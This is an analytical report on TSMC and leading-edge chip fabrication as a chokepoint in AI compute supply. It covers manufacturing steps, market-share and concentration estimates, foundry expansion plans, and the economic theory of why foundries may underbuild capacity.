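# Leading-edge chip fabrication as a chokepoint for AI compute: capacity, investment and disruption

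## How AI chips are made and what makes a step a chokepoint

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes almost all AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), counts TSMC among the main chokepoints in the supply of computing power for AI, along with the makers of a special kind of memory and a Dutch company that builds lithography machines.

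### From design to data centre

Making an accelerator starts with designing its circuits. Nvidia does this itself and hires other companies for every phase of manufacturing, according to the *Business* chapter of its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Companies that work this way are called fabless because they have no fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Design takes engineers, specialised software and close knowledge of the foundry that will make the chip, because each foundry's process has its own rules for how small the parts can be and how close together. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a complicated design now needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced process. A finished design is therefore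 largely tied to one foundry, and moving it to another means redoing much of the work.

The foundry turns the design into masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens of them. TSMC makes masks itself, and spends 10 to 20% of its capital expenditure on masks, advanced packaging and some other items combined.

The next stage, processing the wafers, takes several months. A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in a modern fab, with room for about sixty chips as large as an accelerator. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a mask's pattern onto the film, and etch away or add material where the pattern allows. Then they clean and measure the wafer and start on the next layer. A fab's capacity is the number of wafers it can process, usually per month.

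The finest layers of a chip are hard to print because the wavelength of the light limits how small a feature one exposure can produce. Older lithography machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres and can print much smaller features in a single exposure. An EUV machine weighs about 165 tons, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

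A node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, but the numbers are only labels, and no part of an N3 chip has to measure three nanometres. Here, the leading edge means the newest nodes in volume production, which are N3 and N2 in late 2026. Other sources draw the line elsewhere. TSMC counted everything from 7 nanometres down as "advanced" on its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* groups N5 and N3 because the processors in current accelerators are made on those nodes. Percentages of "advanced" output from different sources can therefore cover different sets of nodes.

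Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it falls steeply as chips get larger. In a simple model where defects are scattered at random, a chip of area *A* on a wafer with *D* defects per unit of area has no defects with probability e^(−*AD*). For illustration, at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of one square centimetre would yield about 90%, and an accelerator of eight square centimetres about 45%. Designers reduce the loss by switching off faulty blocks and selling the chip anyway. An immature process has more defects, which cost an accelerator company far more than they cost a phone company. This is one reason a new fab with the right machines can't immediately replace an old one.

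Before the wafer is cut, test equipment touches probes to each chip and records which ones work, so that manufacturers don't attach expensive memory to a defective processor. This high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a vertical stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor and exchanges data with it over a very large number of short connections. It comes from other companies, mostly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and Epoch AI describes it as the most expensive component of an accelerator.

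The memory makers ship their stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to TSMC, which joins them to the processor using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring, and a substrate underneath connects both to a circuit board. An accelerator cannot be completed without this step. By Epoch AI's accounting, part of Nvidia's stock of unfinished Blackwell chips was waiting for packaging at the end of September 2025. The wafers were complete, but the chips had not yet used any CoWoS capacity or HBM.

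After a final test, contract manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers. Nvidia says it uses companies including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package its final products. The servers go to data centres, where each accelerator draws around 1,000 watts. Chips that arrive before enough power is available have to be stored.

### Two conditions

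A step in chipmaking is a chokepoint if nearly all supply passes through it and no substitute can be ready within the time that matters. This definition is more useful for thinking about interruptions than the looser industry usage, which covers almost any supply constraint. The time must be specified, because almost nothing has a substitute within a day but almost everything does within twenty years.

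Even a company with a very large market share is a chokepoint only for as long as others need to replace its output. Suppose one company assembled nine in ten of the world's AI servers. Other contract manufacturers have trained staff and similar equipment, and if they could take over its orders in two months, losing the company would disrupt supply for only one quarter.

Stocks also matter, because they give fabs more time to find another supplier. Fabs need helium and hydrogen, and by April 2026 events in the Middle East had raised doubts about supplies of both. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said on the TSMC call that the company bought these gases from several suppliers in different regions, held safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on its operations. He did not say how many weeks the stocks would last.

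If a firm with tiny sales made a chemical that every EUV layer needs, and a rival would take two years to match its purity, losing that firm's supply would halt all leading-edge production once the fabs had used up their stocks. Yet the firm would hardly show up in a table of the industry's revenue. The companies at the end of the chain might not even know its name. Nvidia, for example, leaves the purchase of most raw materials to its suppliers.

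ASML is the clearest real case of a sole supplier of something irreplaceable. Its machines last for years, so if ASML delivered nothing for six months, fabs could keep using the machines they already have for as long as spare parts and maintenance held out. Fabs still under construction would be affected first. ASML is therefore a chokepoint for the growth of capacity well before it is one for current output.

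A leading-edge fab meets both conditions for a long time. Wei said on the April call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years in all. The alternative is to move the design to a rival foundry, which Wei had said in January takes about as long, with two to three years to prepare a product for an advanced process and one to two more to bring it to volume.

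Wei was answering questions about competitors both times, and as TSMC's chief executive he has a strong incentive to stress how hard the company is to replace. Samsung also already makes wafers for Nvidia, so not every move would start from scratch. Still, even half of Wei's shortest estimate is eighteen months.

The chokepoint is the step, though, rather than any one building. TSMC can move some work between its fabs. For example, it is converting N5 machines in Tainan, Taiwan, to make N3 wafers. If its other fabs had idle machines, losing one fab would be much like losing the imaginary assembler, but in 2026 they had very few.

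Today's leading accelerators all need HBM, so making it is a chokepoint. No single one of its three makers is a chokepoint, provided the other two have room to expand. The three are also not fully independent of TSMC, whose N3 lines produce base dies, the bottom layer of an HBM stack. TSMC has a near-monopoly on CoWoS, but there may be an alternative. An analyst on the April call said some customers were considering Intel's EMIB packaging method, and Wei agreed that competitors had attractive technology.

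### Chokepoints as power

The word also has a political sense, from work on sanctions and surveillance. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global economic networks tend to grow a few hubs through which most traffic runs, and that states can use those hubs against others. They call a state's capacity to limit or penalise others' use of a hub the "chokepoint effect". Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment messages. Banks built it for efficiency, but by 2016 some 11,000 institutions relied on it, and exclusion from it had become a serious penalty.

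Farrell and Newman argue that a state has this power only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions through which it can order the hub to shut someone out. The United States had much of the internet's infrastructure within its borders and could gather intelligence from it, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off. Oil is their example of a market without a hub, because it has enough sellers that there is no single point to control. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, later described the general idea as bargaining in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain an advantage over others.

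Chips fit this theory reasonably well. Farrell and Newman list increasing returns to scale and learning by doing among the causes of hubs, and both are plausible reasons for TSMC's position. Governments have also used the effect. US export controls restricted the Chinese technology company Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei now has its accelerators made through a separate supply chain.

Jurisdiction, however, is split among several countries. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, and most of the large chip designers are American. The theory implies that when hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. It also implies that using this leverage weakens it. Farrell and Newman thought that the initial US decision to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains had already led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign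 chipmakers.

Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that companies can hold this sort of power too. TSMC could favor some customers over others while capacity is tight, though Wei assured analysts in April that it does not "play favorites".

A step can be a physical chokepoint without any of this. If an earthquake stops the fabs, the chips don't get made, whether or not any government gains from it.

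### One company, one place, too little capacity

The phrase "dependence on Taiwan" combines three conditions that can occur separately. One firm may perform nearly all of a production step. Nearly all of the step may take place in an area that a single earthquake or blockade could disrupt. Or buyers may want more than existing capacity can produce.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona began commercial production in the last quarter of 2024, according to the news service Focus Taiwan, and Wei said in January 2026 that the yield there was almost equal to Taiwan's. If TSMC expanded abroad until half of all leading-edge wafers came from Arizona and Japan, geographic concentration would fall a great deal. Company concentration would not change, so a serious mistake in TSMC's process development could still affect every customer. Making wafers in Arizona also does not move the whole supply chain there.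 In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in the state.

In memory, by contrast, SK Hynix and Samsung compete fiercely, but both make much of their output in South Korea. Splitting orders between them gives a customer some protection against trouble at either company but very little against a war on the Korean peninsula.

A shortage can occur without either kind of concentration. An industry of twenty firms on five continents can run out of capacity if demand grows faster than they build. When a monopolist has idle machines, production is concentrated but there is no shortage. Its customers get their chips promptly and may not think about the concentration until production stops.

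It is important to distinguish these problems because fixing one can make another worse. The fastest way to ease a shortage is often to build next to existing fabs. Wei said in January that TSMC was adding most of its new capacity in Taiwan, where it could make progress most easily, and in April that the newest node has priority for land there because it needs to be close to research and development. Adding capacity in Taiwan eases the shortage but makes production more geographically concentrated.

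Shortage also makes any interruption worse, because no idle line can take over the work. The effect is smaller where AI companies can buy supply away from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips consumed over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, so almost none could be diverted from other users. Apple and Qualcomm also buy advanced wafers for phones, and AI companies could in principle outbid them.

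### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Output data are the natural evidence on how concentrated production is. In its *AI chips* collection, for instance, Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and imports from customs data. Such data can show who makes what and where it goes, but not how quickly anyone could replace it. Investment theory and company records help explain why capacity is no larger or smaller than it is. The theory gives reasons for a foundry to hold back, and the records show what managers told investors when they committed the money. Subsidies and tariffs come closest to an experiment on where companies build fabs.

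The effects of an interruption are harder to estimate. The shortage of 2025 and 2026 provides actual prices under scarcity, but rising demand caused it, not the loss of a fab. Earthquakes, droughts and fires have interrupted production, and they are good evidence on repair times after limited damage. A cut-off, meaning a long and nearly total loss of Taiwan's output, has never happened, so estimates of its effects come only from models and war games, and depend heavily on their assumptions. Converting lost wafers into lost computing power is mostly arithmetic, but it has to separate the compute flow (the new accelerators delivered in a given period) from the compute stock (those already installed, which would keep running). How much AI development would slow down also depends on what developers would do with the chips they still had.

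## Market shares and fab locations: how concentrated production is

### Shares by company

Market researchers publish shares of the whole foundry business every quarter but rarely break out the leading edge. TSMC had a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Taipei research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4%, while UMC and GlobalFoundries, which make chips only on older nodes, had 3.9% and 3.2% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*).

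These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher defines the market. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to have only 44% in 2026, because IDC's "Foundry 2.0" market also includes packaging companies and firms that manufacture their own designs. Neither number is a good measure of the AI chip market, since both include many cheap chips for cars and household electronics.

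TSMC's accounts give a rough lower bound on its share of leading-edge foundry revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $46.7 billion, and 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of its wafer revenue and 3-nanometre chips 33%, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Together, those chips brought in between $16 billion and $19 billion, depending on how much of the total came from wafers. Samsung's foundry revenue from all nodes was $3.26 billion in the previous quarter. Even if all of that came from chips comparable to TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre chips, TSMC would have had more than 80% of foundry revenue at those nodes. The true share is probably closer to 90%, because Samsung also sells many older chips. This estimate excludes the chips Intel makes for itself, and it overstates TSMC's share of wafers if TSMC charges more per wafer.

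TSMC's share is higher still in AI data centres. According to an opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering, it makes essentially 100% of the logic chips in them, which is about right outside China.

### Where the 92% comes from

The best-known figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge production, 92%, is for 2019. It comes from BCG and SIA (2021), a consultancy and the US chipmakers' trade association, which used an industry database of fabs to work out where the world's capacity was that year. The figure covers logic chips below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%.

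Estimates of American advanced capacity depend heavily on the cut-off. Intel's best process at the time was labelled "10 nanometres", so a count of everything below 10 excluded it and put American capacity at zero. CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 10 nanometres and below, which made American capacity substantial and placed Intel beside TSMC and Samsung as one of three firms with virtually all advanced capacity. It also judged Intel's 10-nanometre chips competitive with TSMC's 7-nanometre ones.

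The figure's meaning changed as others repeated it. A June 2021 White House review, quoted in the Taipei Times (2021), attributed the 92% to production by Taiwanese firms, although the original measured capacity by fab location. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* attributed the full 92% to TSMC. In February 2025, ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, still used it as Taiwan's share of capacity, citing a 2023 working paper. In April 2026, The Hilltop (2026), a student newspaper, cited the US International Trade Administration as the source for "over 90 percent".

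Taiwan News repeats a similar claim, that TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and sets the cutoff for "advanced" at 5 nanometres. This may be the same number rounded. It is close to the share that TSMC's revenue suggests for N3 and N2, so it is more plausible than its sourcing alone would make it.

BCG and SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) replaced their earlier 92% figure for Taiwan with 69% in 2022, again below 10 nanometres, and put South Korea at 31%. New Samsung lines probably explain part of the fall, and changes in the counting method may explain some of the rest. Other estimates use different cut-offs. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* looked at 5 nanometres alone, the OECD counted everything below 20 nanometres, and van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reported two TrendForce figures.

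| Source | Year | Nodes counted | Taiwan's share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and SIA | data for 2019 | below 10 nm | 92% |
| CSET | published 2022 | 5 nm | about 85% |
| BCG and SIA | data for 2022 | below 10 nm | 69% |
| van Gerven | published 2023 | made with EUV | 80% |
| van Gerven | published 2023 | 16/14 nm and below | 68% |
| OECD | data for 2025 | below 20 nm | at most 56% |

The last row is calculated from the OECD's figures for Taiwan, the United States and China. It leaves out every other producer, so it can only overstate Taiwan's share. Most of the spread in the table comes from differences in the cut-off for "advanced" chips. A wide definition includes Intel's large American fabs and many older lines, which lowers Taiwan's share.

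Taiwan's share is again high for N3 and N2 in late 2026, because all of TSMC's production at these nodes is still there. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), citing Taiwanese press reports of what TSMC told its suppliers, gives an expected 180,000 N3 wafers and 90,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of the year. Taiwan would have 90% of the total if Samsung and Intel could process 30,000 wafers a month between them at comparable nodes outside Taiwan, and 80% if they could process 67,500. Outsiders don't know the rivals' capacity well enough to give a more exact share. Taiwan's share of working chips should be higher than its share of wafers, because the rivals' yields are lower.

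### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities often reduce a set of market shares to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared shares, in percentage points:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. A market of three firms with 90%, 7% and 3% scores 8,100 + 49 + 9 = 8,158. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 in this example. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

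Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, placed the steps of the AI supply chain on this scale, with values as of July 2026. The chip and computing rows are below.

| Step | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| HBM | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
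| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | none given |
| Chipmaking equipment | 70% (five firms) | none given |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | none given |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | none given |

Akimitsu labels all of these as 2025 market figures, but the last row can't be, because it repeats the 2019 number. The source cited for it is the 2021 CSET report, whose section on fabrication contains only the statement that three firms account for virtually all capacity. Fabrication, the step that matters most here, therefore has the oldest input in the table and no index.

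Revenue shares can fill some of the gap. TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026 put the concentration index for the whole foundry market at about 5,350. The top-ten table in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) gives about 5,075 for the last quarter of 2025, so concentration rose noticeably within six months. The index for the leading edge alone would be around 8,000 if the 90/7/3 split is roughly right.

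The same sum of squared shares can be calculated for countries, but the results show that the input data are weak. BCG and SIA's 92/8 split for 2019 gives 8,528, and their 69/31 split for 2022 gives 5,722.

The index is a poor guide to what a disruption would do. In the 90/7/3 market, the largest firm accounts for 8,100 of the 8,158 points, so a merger of the other two would hardly change the score, though it would matter a great deal to a customer looking for a second supplier. The index also doesn't account for time. BCG and SIA's rule, which treats a step as a chokepoint when one region has more than 65% of it, has a similar problem. They forecast a 47% share for Taiwan below 10 nanometres in 2032, so Taiwan would drop off their list while still making nearly half of the world's supply of these chips.

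### The N3 and N2 fabs

On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei gave dates for each addition to N3 and described the N2 ramp. The table follows the transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*.

| Site | Node | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, existing fabs | N3 | running |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | N2 | since late 2025, still ramping up |
| Tainan, new fab | N3 | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | third quarter of 2027 |
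| Tainan, another new fab | N3 | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab isn't in the table because it makes chips on an older node. The building for the second is complete, and TSMC is now installing machines there. TSMC added the 2028 fab in Tainan to its plans because customers wanted more N3 than it had expected.

Measured in wafers, capacity is growing fast. 정 put N3 capacity at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected it to reach 210,000 by the middle of 2027, with N2 at 110,000 by then. Zeng had reported a target of 165,000 for N3 as recently as March 2026, so these estimates become outdated within months. Wei's statement that annual N2 capacity would more than double in 2027 is consistent with a rise in monthly capacity from 90,000 to 110,000, because N2 started 2026 near zero and averaged perhaps half of its year-end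 level.

TSMC has not published a forecast of how much of its N3 and N2 capacity will be outside Taiwan at the end of 2028, but a rough estimate is a little under 10%. The estimate starts from the 320,000 N3 and N2 wafers a month expected for mid-2027, all of them in Taiwan because no foreign fab is due to make either node in volume before then. It assumes that a new fab eventually processes 30,000 wafers a month, which is close to the OECD's average for advanced logic fabs (72,000 200-millimetre wafers, equivalent to 32,000 300-millimetre wafers). It also assumes that by the end of 2028 Arizona's second fab is full, Japan's has reached 10,000 wafers a month, and Taiwan has added another 60,000 between Tainan and further N2 lines. Total capacity would then be 420,000 wafers a month, with 40,000 of them outside Taiwan.

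If the fabs ramp up more slowly, reaching 20,000 in Arizona and 5,000 in Japan, the share is about 6%. It reaches 17% if a third Arizona fab contributes 20,000, Japan also reaches 20,000 and Taiwan adds only 30,000. In each case, the share of the whole year's output would be lower than the year-end figure, because the foreign fabs would spend much of 2028 ramping up.

Published forecasts for the United States are higher. TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025) forecast that 22% of advanced foundry capacity would be there by 2030, and SemiMedia reported a later TrendForce estimate of 28%. These forecasts cover a later date, more nodes and other companies' fabs. *US on track for 22% of advanced node manufacturing by 2030* (2025) forecasts that Taiwan's corresponding share will fall from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030.

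TSMC plans six fabs in Arizona, as Michigan Public (2025) reported, and aims to make about a third of its N2 and later A16 chips in the United States. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, also said in October that a team was assessing sites in Texas. But over the next few years TSMC intends to build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. If supply from Taiwan were cut off in 2028, the foreign fabs would still produce some chips, but the disruption would be only slightly less serious than without them.

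### Samsung, Intel and the rest

Samsung and Intel both had 2-nanometre-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Both products were the companies' own processors. By the third quarter, TSMC was earning roughly as much from N2, its 2-nanometre process, as Samsung's whole foundry business had earned in the second quarter.

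Samsung is still the most credible alternative to TSMC. It has EUV machines, long experience of making other companies' chips, and some 2-nanometre business from Tesla, according to Lapedus in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*. Its weakness is yield. Low yields at 3 nanometres drove customers away, according to TrendForce data posted on SemiWiki. UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* reported that in mid-2026 the research firm Counterpoint still listed a better 2-nanometre yield among Samsung's main goals. Much of Samsung's recent growth has come from 4- and 5-nanometre chips instead.

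Intel's comparable process is 18A. In *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, Tom's Hardware expected 18A yields to reach the industry's normal level only in 2027. Intel's foundry division had revenue of $4.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than Samsung's, but most of it came from making Intel's own products. The division must win large outside customers before it can substitute for TSMC. Counterpoint Research (2026) named an Apple laptop chip as a possible first big order and expected tight supply at TSMC to help both Intel and Samsung.

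SMIC has plenty of customers, and its revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, but it can't buy EUV machines. CSET judged in 2021 that the Dutch export ban already kept China from building capacity beyond 7 nanometres. SMIC matters for Chinese accelerators but can't supply a company that needs N3 wafers. Rapidus, a start-up the Japanese government finances, has been preparing a 2-nanometre fab in Hokkaido and plans volume production in 2027. It has no record of commercial output, so its yield can't yet be judged.

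Tesla and SpaceX have launched a chipmaking project called Terafab, which could have become a new competitor to TSMC. But Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and that TSMC would have to run any fab it used this way. The talks had not produced an agreement. If they succeed, the United States will get another advanced fab and TSMC's share of the industry will rise.

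### Why a design can't simply move

To move a chip design to another foundry, engineers have to redo its physical layout, though they can reuse most of the code that describes its logic. They build the layout from small standard circuits that differ for each foundry's process, and from ready-made blocks, such as the HBM interface, that a supplier has tested on that process. Transistors and wires also behave differently at another foundry, which changes when signals arrive, so the engineers have to check the whole chip again and then get new masks.

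Packaging also makes it harder to move a design to another foundry. Large accelerators now combine several chips in one package. According to an article in Semiconductor Engineering, TSMC has to make all of them except the memory for the package to yield well and reach volume production on time. A customer that moved one of these chips to Samsung would need TSMC to agree to package it, or would have to move the packaging as well.

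The time wafers spend in the fab sets a minimum that more engineering effort can't reduce. If wafers take four months, a first test run, one corrected run and the first production lot take a year, not counting the redesign or the tests of whether the chip survives years of heavy use. Eighteen months therefore looks optimistic for a complex accelerator. Wei's three to five years is more plausible for a company starting from nothing.

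A customer can switch foundries faster if it prepares the same product for both in advance, but this requires doing the physical design twice. The second foundry can also replace only as many chips as it has the capacity to make. BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that replacing all of Taiwan's foundry capacity, including older nodes, would take at least three years and $350 billion.

### ASML

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all need EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML, so a customer who leaves TSMC for one of the others still depends on ASML. Foundry market shares understate concentration at the leading edge because they leave out this shared dependence.

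ASML also depends on sole suppliers. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, according to BCG and SIA. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the laser from Trumpf, both German companies, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer builds the light source. A long stoppage at any of these three could delay new machines everywhere.

ASML sold between 40 and 50 EUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025. This was about half the capacity it had planned in November 2022, when it told investors it was preparing to make 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It also planned to be able to make 20 High-NA EUV machines a year by 2027 or 2028, a newer type with larger optics that prints finer lines.

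By October 2026 equipment supply had tightened, Huang said on TSMC's call, and the company was working with toolmakers well ahead of time. The High-NA expansion won't ease supply for TSMC, because Wei plans to start using those machines only in 2030. How quickly TSMC can equip its new fabs in Tainan, Arizona and Japan depends on deliveries of standard machines.

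## Investment theory: why a foundry may build less than its customers want

A foundry has to commit money to a fab years before it knows how many chips its customers will want. A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes two to three years to build. If demand is then lower than expected, the foundry can't recover the money by selling the machines, because the few other companies that could use them probably have spare capacity too.

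Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1980s, mostly for mines, power stations and memory chips. Their work offers several reasons for a foundry to build less than its customers want, and a few to build more.

### The fab as a bet

Suppose a foundry is considering one extra unit of capacity. The unit costs 4 a year, in any unit of money, whether or not it runs. If demand is high it earns 10 a year after running costs. If demand is low it stands idle and earns nothing. With *p* as the probability of high demand, the expected profit is

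10*p* − 4

and the foundry builds only if *p* is above 40%.

At 35% the foundry expects to lose 0.5 a year, so it doesn't build. But its customers would also profit from the chips. Suppose they would make a further 50 per unit if demand is high, or 17.5 in expectation. The foundry doesn't count that profit. A single company that owned both the foundry and the data centres would build whenever 60*p* exceeded 4, or *p* was above about 7%. Between 7% and 40%, the foundry turns down fabs that have a positive expected profit for the industry as a whole.

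If the chance of high demand is 35%, a payment of just over 0.5 a year would persuade the foundry to build, whether it came from customers or a government. The payment would be worthwhile for customers if their own gain in the high-demand case was more than 1.43. Raising the price in that case from 10 to just above 11.43 would also persuade the foundry. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure of 50.

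Because the rule is a threshold and fabs are large, small changes in *p* can cause large changes in capacity. Say a foundry has plans for three fabs and puts the probability that demand will fill them at 55% for the first, 41% for the second and 38% for the third. It builds two. If it raised each estimate by three percentage points, it would build all three, and if it lowered each by three points, it would build only one.

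Real revisions can be much bigger than that. In January 2026 TSMC raised its forecast for annual growth in AI accelerator revenue through 2029 from the mid-40s to the mid-to-high 50s per cent (Bajarin, 2026, *The Reordering To AI/HPC*). Over five years, revenue would grow 9.5-fold at 57% a year, compared with 6.4-fold at 45%.

### The value of waiting

In the analysis so far, the foundry must invest now or never. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in the standard book on investments a firm can delay but not undo, treat the chance to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the firm can no longer wait to see how the market develops. An investment should therefore earn enough to cover the value of the lost option as well as its own cost.

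In the example, suppose the new node will be valuable for five years and the foundry learns whether demand is high only when those years begin. The unit costs 20 in total (4 a year for five years), all committed at the start. A foundry that orders ahead has the fab ready in time, and its expected profit is 50*p* − 20, ignoring interest. A foundry that waits builds only if demand is high, but it misses some sales during construction. If construction takes one year, its expected profit is *p*(40 − 20), or 20*p*. Ordering ahead is therefore better only if *p* is above 67%. At 50%, the expected profit is 5 from ordering ahead and 10 from waiting, so the foundry should wait.

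Uncertain demand can greatly reduce how much capacity a firm should build. In an example from Pindyck's *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986), a firm would install 1.5 units of capacity if it knew its future demand, but 0.67 units if demand fluctuated at random with a standard deviation of 20% a year. Pindyck considered 20% conservative for many industries. The firm in his model also invests in spurts, adding capacity only when demand rises above its previous peak, even though it could expand in tiny amounts.

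Pindyck assumed that a firm can install new capacity instantly, and this matters a great deal for fabs. In the example, a longer construction time makes waiting less attractive, because the foundry misses more of the good years:

| Construction time | Value of waiting for news | Foundry orders ahead if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20*p* | 67% |
| 2 years | 10*p* | 50% |
| 3 years | 0 | 40% |

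At three years the option to wait is worth nothing and the threshold returns to its starting level. More general models give similar results. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, studied a firm such as an electric utility and found that uncertainty delays investment when construction is quick. With long but realistic construction times, uncertainty had much less effect and could even speed up investment. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that with a long enough delay, rising uncertainty first increases investment and then reduces it. The firm can leave a plant idle when demand is low but can't build one quickly when demand is high, so a wider range of possible demand makes it more valuable to have the plant already.

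Waiting is also worth less if expansion will be harder later. Dixit and Pindyck (1997) showed in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* that waiting has value because the firm can expand later. Irreversibility matters for a different reason, which is that the firm can't undo its investment if things go badly. A foundry that expects a long queue for EUV machines, or a shortage of land beside its existing fabs, therefore has less to gain by waiting.

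Resale value encourages building because it limits the loss. Dixit and Pindyck doubt that it helps much in practice. A steelmaker, for example, wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, but then nobody will pay close to the cost of a new one. A foundry can sometimes do better by reusing the machines itself, as TSMC does when it converts N5 lines to N3. If reuse recovered 1 of the 4 in the low-demand case, the foundry would build at any probability of high demand above 33%.

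The value of waiting is probably a weaker explanation for scarce fabs than its fame suggests. The explanation is strongest where a foundry can split the decision, for instance by putting up a building early and ordering most of the machines once demand is clearer.

### Learning from experience

Chips get cheaper to make with practice, mainly because yields rise. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this effect using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on seven generations of memory chips and 32 firms that made them. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. They estimated that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm, and experience with one generation helped little with the next.

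This gives a foundry a reason to build more, and earlier. If running the extra unit cut the total cost of later wafers by more than 1.43, the foundry in the example would build at 35%.

The saving is small, though, for a firm that already makes almost all of the output. At the rate Irwin and Klenow found, a leader that adds 10% to its total past output cuts its costs by about 3%. Experience helps TSMC more by protecting it from rivals. If a leader had made 90% of all the wafers at a node and its closest rival 7%, the rival's costs would be about 37% higher than the leader's, even counting what it learned from the leader. But little of this learning carries over between generations, so the rival would get a new chance with each node. Memory chips from the 1980s are a distant comparison for N2 processors, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

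### Broken promises

The foundry gets 10 only if customers keep their word. Once the fab is built, the foundry can't recover the 4 it spent, and if it has no other buyer it will accept 5 rather than leave the unit idle. A customer who understands this can promise 10 beforehand and demand a discount afterwards. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the foundry expects to end up with 8, it needs *p* to be above 50% to justify building.

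TSMC is fairly safe from this kind of pressure while chips are scarce, because another customer would take the capacity. Samsung or Intel would run a greater risk by building a fab around one big order. Chip designers can also come under pressure, because after spending two or three years preparing a product for TSMC's process, they cannot realistically refuse a price increase.

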